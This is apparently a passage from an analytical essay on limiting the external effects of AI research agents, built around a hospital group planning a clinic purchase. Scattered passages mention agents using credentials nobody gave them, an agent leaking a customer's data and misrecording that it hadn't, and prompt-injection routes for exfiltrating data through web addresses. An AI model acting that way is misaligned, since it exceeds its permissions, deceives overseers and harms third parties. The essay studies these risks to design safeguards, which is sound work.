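
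At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that a claim about the conduct of Perplexity's own employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December, the judge had dismissed parts of the amended suit but let the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). Neither the hearing nor the ruling settled whether Perplexity broke the law.

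Terms of service can cover almost anything, which makes them an awkward basis for deciding when information gathering becomes action. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, worries that people would have to research whether they are permitted to visit each site they use. He also recognizes that site owners need some legal power to keep out hostile visitors, but expects them to claim more than they need. A planner that obeyed all such terms would have to ask before opening even one public page if the site's terms banned automated reading.

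The 2026 cases of persistent agents involved both public and restricted access. The UN's trade statistics were open to everyone, so under the reasoning in hiQ the scans were probably not hacking, though a court might treat the rejected requests differently. The agent that fetched Census data used login details to get access it wasn't meant to have. But the CFAA requires intentional access by a person or company, and it isn't obvious that a developer intends what its agent does during a task. The Medicare case falls under Australian law.

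A call can have permission from everyone involved in it and still do harm. The vendor is happy to sell the credit check and the hospital group is happy to buy it, but nobody asked the clinic chain. The permission test covers the person who wants the information and the one who holds it, and leaves out the one it is about. (US law does restrict who may obtain a consumer's credit report, but that protection doesn't extend to companies.)

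### How large an effect

Researchers who study side effects have tried to measure how much an agent changes the world, so that its training can penalize large changes. Victoria Krakovna, Laurent Orseau and colleagues proposed one such measure, relative reachability, in a paper first released in 2018. It compares the agent's current situation c with a baseline b, usually the situation if the agent had done nothing. If R(x, s) is a number from 0 to 1 for how easily the agent can get from x to a possible state s, and there are N possible states, the penalty is

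(1/N) × the sum over all s of max(0, R(b, s) − R(c, s))

Suppose only two facts matter: whether the clinic owners know of the group's interest and whether the hospital has hired a new surgeon. That makes four possible states. At first, the planner could help bring about any of them. Once the owners know, it can never again help bring about the two states in which they don't, so the penalty is (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5.

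But if the designer had listed "the search company has a log entry" instead of "the owners know", one search would also carry a penalty of 0.5. In a complete description of the world, almost every call makes something permanently true, so a designer has to choose which facts are worth keeping reversible.

*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020), by Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli, gives the agent a set of extra goals that it isn't supposed to pursue. The penalty for an action is the total change, up or down, in how well the agent could achieve those goals compared with doing nothing. This discourages the agent from gaining power as well as from breaking things.

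The measure gives wrong results when applied naively to research. Suppose "make money on the clinics" is an extra goal in the earlier bid example. Bidding blind was worth 1 and asking the broker first was worth 4, so asking gets a penalty of 3 merely because the planner learns something. If the broker's gossip raises the price, asking first is worth only 3.2, and the penalty falls to 2.2 even though asking now does more harm. Turner and colleagues tested their measure in small grid worlds where the agent could see everything, so this problem didn't come up.

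Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, criticizes both measures more broadly because they require someone to observe the state of the world, which is possible in a grid world but not in open-ended settings. Little research has addressed what to do when part of the state is hidden, as when the clinic planner can't see the broker's phone calls.

The penalty also depends on the baseline. If the planner compares the world with how it was at the start, it is penalized when another buyer pushes up the price. A fairer baseline is the world as it would have been without the call. If the baseline is what a human consultant would have done, the penalty might be close to zero even though the owners would still hear about the purchase.

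A cruder size test avoids the formal measures and just estimates the expected loss h from a call. The threshold then needn't be arbitrary. If asking the manager costs c in time and delay, and the manager would refuse the call with probability r, asking is worthwhile when

r × h > c

Suppose an interruption causes a loss of 0.02 units. In the rough figures used earlier, all the searches for one plan together had an expected loss of about 0.003, so the loss from asking about them would be greater than any loss it could prevent, even if the manager always refused. The broker email had an expected loss of 0.67, so the planner should ask if the chance of refusal is more than about 3%. Those figures leave the nurses' losses out of h, and including them would lower the chance of refusal needed to justify asking.

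All of this depends on a forecast made before the call. If the planner has no information about the mark a credit check leaves on a credit file, it will estimate h as zero and run the check.

### Rules that combine the tests

Some authors combine several of these ideas. *From Recommender to Actor*, an article in *Minds and Machines* about retrieval tools that become agents once they can call other software, proposes four criteria for when a model's output stops being advice and becomes an act: causal efficacy, autonomy, irreversibility and moral salience. The author's companion post, *When the Machine Starts to Act*, restates these as questions. Can the system change something outside itself, does it choose the means, would the consequences be hard to undo, and do they matter for people, rights, resources, institutions or trust?

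The broker email meets all four criteria. The credit check arguably does too, if it leaves a mark that a bank can see. These criteria work better than the label test, and requiring moral salience excludes the log entries that make the change test useless. The autonomy criterion is harder to justify if the concern is external effects. If the manager had dictated the email word for word, the planner would have chosen nothing, but the broker would have learned just as much. Autonomy is relevant to who is responsible for the email, which is closer to the article's concern.

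The account also begins from a contrast between retrieving information and intervening in the world. *When the Machine Starts to Act* describes searching for flights as part of a gradual slide towards letting AI act for people. The post's main concern is that people will stop making their own decisions, and a search leaves the decision with them. The search can still be an intervention from the query recipient's point of view.

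AI companies' rules for their models mostly consider both whether an action is permitted and how large its side effects are. The late 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec require a model working on its own to stay within a scope agreed with the user. The scope can cover which side effects are acceptable and how much time, money and data the model may use. Within that scope, the model should keep side effects small, especially irreversible ones, and tell the user about any they would want to know about. But it should also finish on time and avoid pestering the user with questions, so it has to weigh these aims against each other without a fixed cutoff.

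Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, is broadly similar. Under it, Claude should stay within what it has been asked and authorized to do, and shouldn't harm third parties on a user's behalf. It should be especially careful about destructive steps, and the best time to stop and check with a person is usually just before one.

The constitution also holds Claude to a higher standard for things nobody told it to do, which would cover a planner that decides by itself to email a broker. It treats harm that Claude causes directly as worse than harm that comes through someone else's free choice. Most harm from leaked searches comes through such a choice, because the owner who hears of a purchase decides to raise the price. Ranking harms this way may be reasonable for assigning blame, but a planner that did so would give leaks less weight than their cost to the hospital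 group justifies.

Both documents protect third parties more explicitly than the product promises described at the start, which mostly cover the user's own property. But both are instructions to a model, and the agents that used other people's keys in 2026 show that training doesn't always make a model follow its instructions.

### A scale for effects, a line for permission

Each test suits a different use. A developer deciding which tools to load needs the label test, because it is the only one available before the planner starts. The change test suits engineers who have to restore a system to its earlier state. A hospital group worried about secrecy should use the observer test and name the people who mustn't find out. A company designing a training score can use the purpose test to detect when the score rewards meddling. Lawyers will keep using the permission test, and the size test is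 the natural choice for deciding when to interrupt a manager.

The size test, if it counts harm to outsiders, comes closest to what people care about in the propose-only promise. It also works better as a scale than as a single cutoff. A planner could make searches freely, record credit checks for later review, ask once before a large batch of requests, and ask every time before emailing a stranger. A single cutoff would have to group credit checks with either searches or emails, although they fall between the two.

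The scale has to apply to a whole task, because 4,000 fetches of the price page may do harm even though one is harmless. For leaks, adding up small losses isn't enough because of the mosaic effect. A designer could instead measure clues in bits, where one bit doubles the odds that an outsider assigns to the truth. A search that triples the odds uses about 1.6 bits, so a budget of five bits would allow three such searches and require permission for the fourth.

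Osogami proposes an even simpler scale, the number of steps an agent takes without a person. If experience shows that every sequence of up to T − 1 actions has very low risk, regulators may allow sequences of T. The proposal is aimed at catastrophic risks, and it has the great advantage that anyone can count steps without forecasting anything. For research, though, it wrongly ranks the email, which is one step, below the price fetches, which are 4,000. Osogami also assumes that people can easily identify harmful single actions and exclude them during development, which is doubtful when a credit check looks like any other lookup.

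Someone or something also has to estimate the effects. If the planner does this itself, and training rewards it for finishing, its estimates may be biased low. A separate model or a fixed table of estimates for each tool would be less biased, but would draw on less information about the particular call.

Some calls should also need permission, however small their expected effect. One agent used someone else's login to fetch Census data that was public anyway. An honest forecast of the damage might have been close to zero, so a planner guided only by the scale would have used the login. A rule against using credentials that nobody gave the planner requires no forecast, so it still works when the planner is wrong about what a login gives access to.

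## Ways to limit the effects of research, and what they cost

The surest way to avoid external effects is to have the planner work only from a snapshot of the web and make no live requests. Looser designs allow live requests under certain conditions, trading some protection for fresher or more complete answers.

### Planning from a stored copy

If the hospital group keeps a snapshot on its own computers, no search company learns of its interest in the clinics and no broker gets an email. The planner can still have effects by saving notes and questioning the manager. If an outside company hosts the snapshot, it can read the queries. Collecting the pages puts a load on websites, but it doesn't reveal the question because it happens before anyone asks about the clinics.

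Storage is a fairly small obstacle. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used a collection of 100,195 web documents averaging about 32,000 characters, or roughly 3.2 gigabytes of text, which would fit on a phone. *CORE* (2026) tests agents on a collection of 553 million documents containing 400 billion tokens (pieces of words). At about four characters per token, that is roughly 1.6 terabytes, which would fit on one large disk.

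The main loss is freshness. If a fact changes at random, once every m days on average, the chance that it hasn't changed after t days is

e^(−t/m)

A price that changes every two weeks on average has only a 12% chance of still being current in a 30-day-old snapshot. A clinic's address that changes about once in ten years has a 99% chance. Snapshots therefore work much better for merger rules and past accounts than for prices. They can't supply facts that nobody has written down, such as whether the owners would sell.

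Chen and colleagues tested how well models do without the live web, using questions from BrowseComp, the test of hard-to-find facts mentioned earlier. GPT-5, then new, answered 55.9% of them from the fixed collection with an older keyword search and 70.1% with a modern search method. GPT-4.1 answered 35.4% when it had to search and 93.5% when it was given the right documents, so most of its difficulty was in finding them.

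These scores don't allow a fair comparison with live search, because Chen and colleagues kept only questions that their collection could answer. Of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions, they dropped 124 because the model they used to gather evidence supplied none, 137 because they couldn't download a cited page, and 175 because human checkers couldn't confirm the evidence. That left 830, about two thirds. A hospital group can't drop its question when the evidence is missing. *UniACE* (2026) describes a later attempt to fill the gap by sending agents to the live web and storing the pages they found, so this approach still required live research first.

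*Benchmarking Hybrid Deep Research Across Database Querying and Web Search* (2026) comes closest to a fair test. It compares the live web with a fixed collection using the same model, Qwen3.5. Each of its 380 questions requires both a database query and a web search, and the model tried each one eight times under two kinds of agent software.

| Agent software | Source | Solved at least once (%) | Average success (%) |
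|---|---|---|---|
| smolagents | Live web | 58.95 | 32.80 |
| smolagents | Fixed collection | 56.58 | 32.43 |
| MiroFlow | Live web | 66.32 | 32.43 |
| MiroFlow | Fixed collection | 63.42 | 32.76 |

The live web let the agents solve 9 more questions at least once with smolagents and 11 more with MiroFlow, but barely changed average success. Using a stronger model made a far bigger difference. GLM-5.2 averaged 49.2% with MiroFlow and the fixed collection. But the questions drew on Wikipedia and a public web collection, so the stored documents were likely to contain the answers. The result is good evidence that agents do nearly as well on average with a snapshot when it covers the question, but it doesn't show how often a snapshot would cover a manager's question.

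Models may also know some of the answers already. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that people searching the web solved 30% of BrowseComp's questions and 31% of a newer set, so the two sets seem about equally hard to research. If a model does worse on the newer set, it was probably relying on its training for the older one. Testing a snapshot on facts that the model has partly memorised will make the snapshot look better than it is.

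A dated snapshot would also let the hospital group test a planner on a purchase it made two years ago without contacting anyone, as long as later information stays out. In one audit in *OWE-Bench* (2026), 3 of 300 paper-search sessions on a dated snapshot returned content that was too new or impossible to date. A simple filter on publication dates let through more later information. A model's forecasts on 150 settled questions beat the prediction market's prices from the cutoff date when it searched with the filter, but only matched them when it used the snapshot.

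### Caches and public addresses

A cache keeps copies of pages and replaces each copy when it gets too old. Suppose copies last an hour and the planner fetches the clinics' price page 4,000 times over ten hours. The chain's website gets only about ten visits, but the planner sees prices up to an hour old. A cache helps less with obscure pages, because if nobody else has requested a page recently, the cache has no copy and the planner's request goes to the site.

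OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a looser rule, under which the agent may visit live pages but automatically opens only addresses that are already public. The rule defends against web pages that trick a model into opening an address with private data added to the end, which the attacker can then read in the site's log.

To apply the rule, OpenAI uses a crawler, a program that explores the public web and lists the addresses it finds. The crawler has no access to users' conversations, so an address on its list is unlikely to contain a user's secrets. The agent can open an address if that exact address is on the list. Otherwise the agent has to try another site, or the user has to approve the visit after a warning. OpenAI decided that a list of trusted websites would not be enough, because a trusted site can forward visitors elsewhere and a strict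 list would produce so many warnings that people might click through them.

The rule would probably have prevented most of the Web Accelerator deletions too, because a public crawler wouldn't have found delete links behind a login. It does much less to hide the hospital group's interest, because the chain's finance pages are public. The planner can still open them, and the chain's server will log the visits.

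OpenAI claims only that the rule stops an address from quietly leaking the user's data, and it may not always do even that. An attacker could publish a page for each of 1,024 clinic chains and wait for the crawler to list them. If a hostile instruction then led the planner to open the page for the chain it was researching, a single visit to a public address would reveal the chain to the attacker.

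The rule also makes some pages harder to reach. Many statistics sites put the user's query in the address, and an unusual query produces an address that no crawler has seen. For sites that opt out of OpenAI's catalogue, ChatGPT asks the user to confirm every link. In deep research, OpenAI applies a similar check to both searches and page visits. If it detects that a call would send out information from the conversation, it asks the user to confirm or blocks the call. Research on the clinic chain would still have to send out the chain's name, as with the name filters described earlier.

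### Sites to read and sites to act on

In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025) describes a design that sorts websites into two groups for each task. Google's AI agent may read sites in the first group, and may also click and type on sites in the second. A separate program decides which sites are relevant to the task, without seeing web content that could contain hostile instructions. The agent can pass what it reads only to sites in the second group.

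For the clinic plan, the chain's website would go in the first group, and the second might be empty. The planner could then read the site but not fill in its contact form or type into its search box, though "read-only" access usually allows searching. It would miss facts that appear only after a visitor fills something in, such as a supplier's price for 20 ultrasound machines.

The sites the planner reads still receive its requests. A second model checks whether each action serves the user's goal, but a credit check on the chain serves the manager's goal, so the model would probably allow it. The agent also has to ask the user before it opens certain banking or medical sites or signs in with a saved password, and it should pause before sending a message.

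Chrome's first version simplified the full design by tracking only the sites where the agent could act. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, from the University of Washington, describes tests from early 2026 in which the separation between sites in several AI browsers was only as strong as the agent's resistance to hostile instructions.

### Approving the questions first, then the plan

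In two-stage approval, a person first approves what the planner will ask, whom it will ask and how often, and later judges the resulting plan. Below is a research plan that the planner in the clinic example might submit, with the answer the manager might give.

| Question | Recipient | Limit | Manager's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many patients live near the clinics? | The hospital's own database | 5 queries | Yes |
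| What does the chain owe? | A search company | 10 searches, none naming the hospital group | Yes |
| What do the clinics charge? | The chain's website | 20 pages, from stored copies if possible | Yes |
| Is the chain's credit good? | A data vendor | 1 check, of a kind other lenders can't see | Yes |
| Would the owners sell? | A broker | 1 email | No, put it in the plan |

Ordinary software then enforces the recipients and limits, so the planner can't email the broker even if it later decides that would help. In the finished plan, the planner answers the first four questions and proposes asking the broker, then bidding if the owners will sell. If the manager rejects the plan because of the chain's debts, the broker never learns of the plan.

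If the manager rejects half of such plans, this arrangement prevents half of the emails. The group loses some time, but it still gets the broker's answer before bidding, so it avoids failed bids as before. The approved calls still have their effects. For example, the search company still receives ten searches.

Research is hard to list in advance. Suppose a search shows that the chain owes money to its landlord, and the planner would next look up the landlord. If the manager approved exact search terms, the planner has to stop and ask. If the manager approved "the chain's debts" as a topic, the planner can continue, but it also has more freedom to stray from its task. If the planner makes 300 calls and 2% fall outside the approved topics, it interrupts the manager six times, compared with 300 times if every call needed approval.

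That difference matters because people who approve many requests stop paying close attention to them, a problem called approval fatigue. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but rejected 39% of its plans. Many of the prompts were surely harmless, and a user may reject a plan to get a better one. Still, people seem more willing to object to a whole plan than to one command.

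Anthropic also commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary prompts. Only 13.6% caught it. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful, and Anthropic published the figures to support replacing manual approval with an automated check. But if the real rates are similar, a harmful call at prompt 200 would usually get through.

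Even 17% is a low rate, so the list has to be understandable as well as short. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) reports that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and files. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't give them enough information, for example by showing a command but not its effect on their files. By the same reasoning, "run credit check" is a poor line in a research plan without a note of who will see the check.

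It also matters whether the first stage settles which actions are allowed. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised a simulated assistant that sometimes went beyond what they had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, a second decided only on actions that a model flagged, and a third first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never". The rule-setters blocked 20 percentage points less of the unrequested activity than the group that decided on every action.

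This is probably because 81% of their rules were "ask", which only postponed the decision, and they then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. The pattern held for actions that only read data. The assistant read bank transactions for 17 of the 35 rule-setters (49%) and for 35% of the people who approved each action. The groups were small, and some rule-setters joined later without random assignment, but the experiment suggests that a manager should answer yes or no to as many lines as possible at the start.

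A refusal should also cover more than one call. The interviews and discussion in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) raise the question of what a denial means when an agent can find another way to do the same thing. If the manager refuses the email to the broker, the planner might write to the chain's accountant instead. The instruction "Tell nobody outside the group that we are interested" would rule out both. The paper also warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a need to get on with the work, so software shouldn't treat it as a reason to widen the planner's permissions.

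Software can do some of the manager's checking. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. A similar program could compare each call with the approved list and send a person only the calls that aren't on it. It probably wouldn't match the 89% rate, because it is harder to judge whether a search reveals too much than whether a command deletes files.

### Budgets, identification and records

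A looser design lets the planner choose its own calls within a budget. Chen and colleagues provide some evidence of how much a budget might reduce accuracy. They ran one model, gpt-oss-120B, at three levels of effort. At the lowest level, it averaged 2.2 searches and answered 24.9% of questions correctly. At the middle level, it averaged 9.6 searches and answered 37.6%, and at the highest, it averaged 18.4 and answered 42.9%. Accuracy rose by about 1.7 percentage points per extra search between the lowest and middle levels, but by only about 0.6 between the middle and highest.

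Limiting the model to ten searches might therefore have lowered its score by about five points, though this is a rough guess because the model also reasoned for longer at higher effort. A better search method raised GPT-5's score by 14 points while slightly reducing its number of searches.

One budget for all calls would count the broker email the same as a page fetch. It would be more useful to set separate limits for each recipient and to count the clues that requests reveal as well as the requests themselves. The penalties and name filters tested in MosaicLeaks could let a planner make more requests before it uses up its budget for clues. Private information retrieval is still too limited for ordinary web search. No budget protects against a single harmful call, and a planner needs to be able to answer "not found" when its budget runs out.

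Honest identification lets website owners respond to an AI agent's calls, though it doesn't reduce the number of calls. A moderator who finds thousands of strange posts on a wiki could complain to the right company or block its agents. The AI company should identify itself and give a contact and a task number. It needn't name its customer, because "hospital group researching acquisitions" in a visitor log would reveal the planned purchase. A plain label is easy to fake, so the company would also have to sign its requests cryptographically.

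If a planner identifies itself, sites may shut it out. Lù, Kamath and colleagues worry in *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* (2025) that enforcing robots.txt, a file that tells automated programs what to avoid on a site, would treat an agent that helps a disabled person like a program that copies whole websites. Site owners could also charge identified agents more, which would reward agents that lie about their identity.

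One option is to make a planner's notes expire. Under the simplest rule, the software deletes everything the planner saved for a plan when the manager rejects that plan, unless the manager chooses to keep something. The broker's $12 million figure would then not reach next month's budget. But the group would also lose useful notes, such as a correct summary of the merger rules, and would have to repeat that research and its external effects. Setting expiry dates by type of fact would be less wasteful, with a few weeks for prices and perhaps a year for regulations. Under either rule, the software would have to delete documents based on an expired note, or the broker's figure could return through them.

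Finally, the planner's software can include a list of its calls with the plan. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how such records affect approval. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks permission to send the file. The recipient is allowed and the file name looks ordinary, so the reviewer can detect the problem only by connecting the request to the earlier copying.

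The 80 volunteers were in four groups of 20, and each group saw a different version of the approval request. The group with a bare prompt approved 55.0% of the forbidden requests. The group that saw the user's original instructions and a log in order of time approved 32.5%. Another group saw the same facts with an added sentence connecting the relevant steps, and approved 24.2%. It is uncertain whether the connected version was better than the log, since the 95% interval runs from about 20 points better to 4 points worse. Decisions also took longer with the evidence, with a median of 39 seconds for the log and 33 for the connected version, compared with 16 for the bare prompt.

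For the clinic plan, a summary such as "ten searches named the chain, and nobody outside the group received a message" would be more useful than 300 log entries. Hossain and colleagues took their facts from a separate recorder rather than the agent's own account of its work. That seems wise, because the agent described earlier leaked a customer's risk flags and recorded that it hadn't. However, their reviewers could still stop the action, and a list attached to the finished plan arrives too late for that.

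### Building websites for agents

The planner's developer or user is responsible for all of these measures. Lù and colleagues propose that websites offer a separate, standard interface for agents, which would move part of the work to site owners. An owner could specify what agents may read or change and require a person to confirm destructive steps. Standard operations would also have the same outcome on different sites, so a planner would have to guess less about what a request does.

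The interface could also send less data. A gallery of high-resolution images might take more than 100 megabytes to load, most of which an agent doesn't need. Raw web pages can be expensive for the agent's user too. Lù and colleagues estimate that a 20-step task on very large pages could cost around $40 with a 2025 model.

They also suggest a queue that limits how many agents use a site at once. In the earlier example, where two groups of agents together overloaded a small site, a queue could admit one group at a time. Human visitors would then wait about 0.6 seconds for a page, as they did with one group, but the second group would get its answers later. The planner's developer can't provide this protection because it doesn't know what other companies' agents are doing.

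Lù and colleagues deliberately offer no prototype because they think researchers and site owners should develop the design together. Owners would have some reason to adopt it, since it could save them money on handling heavy agent traffic. But a volunteer who runs a wiki with two edits a year has little time to install a new interface, and agents could still use the ordinary pages of any site without one. Owners also have their own interests, and the clinic chain might design its interface to find out who is asking about its debts.
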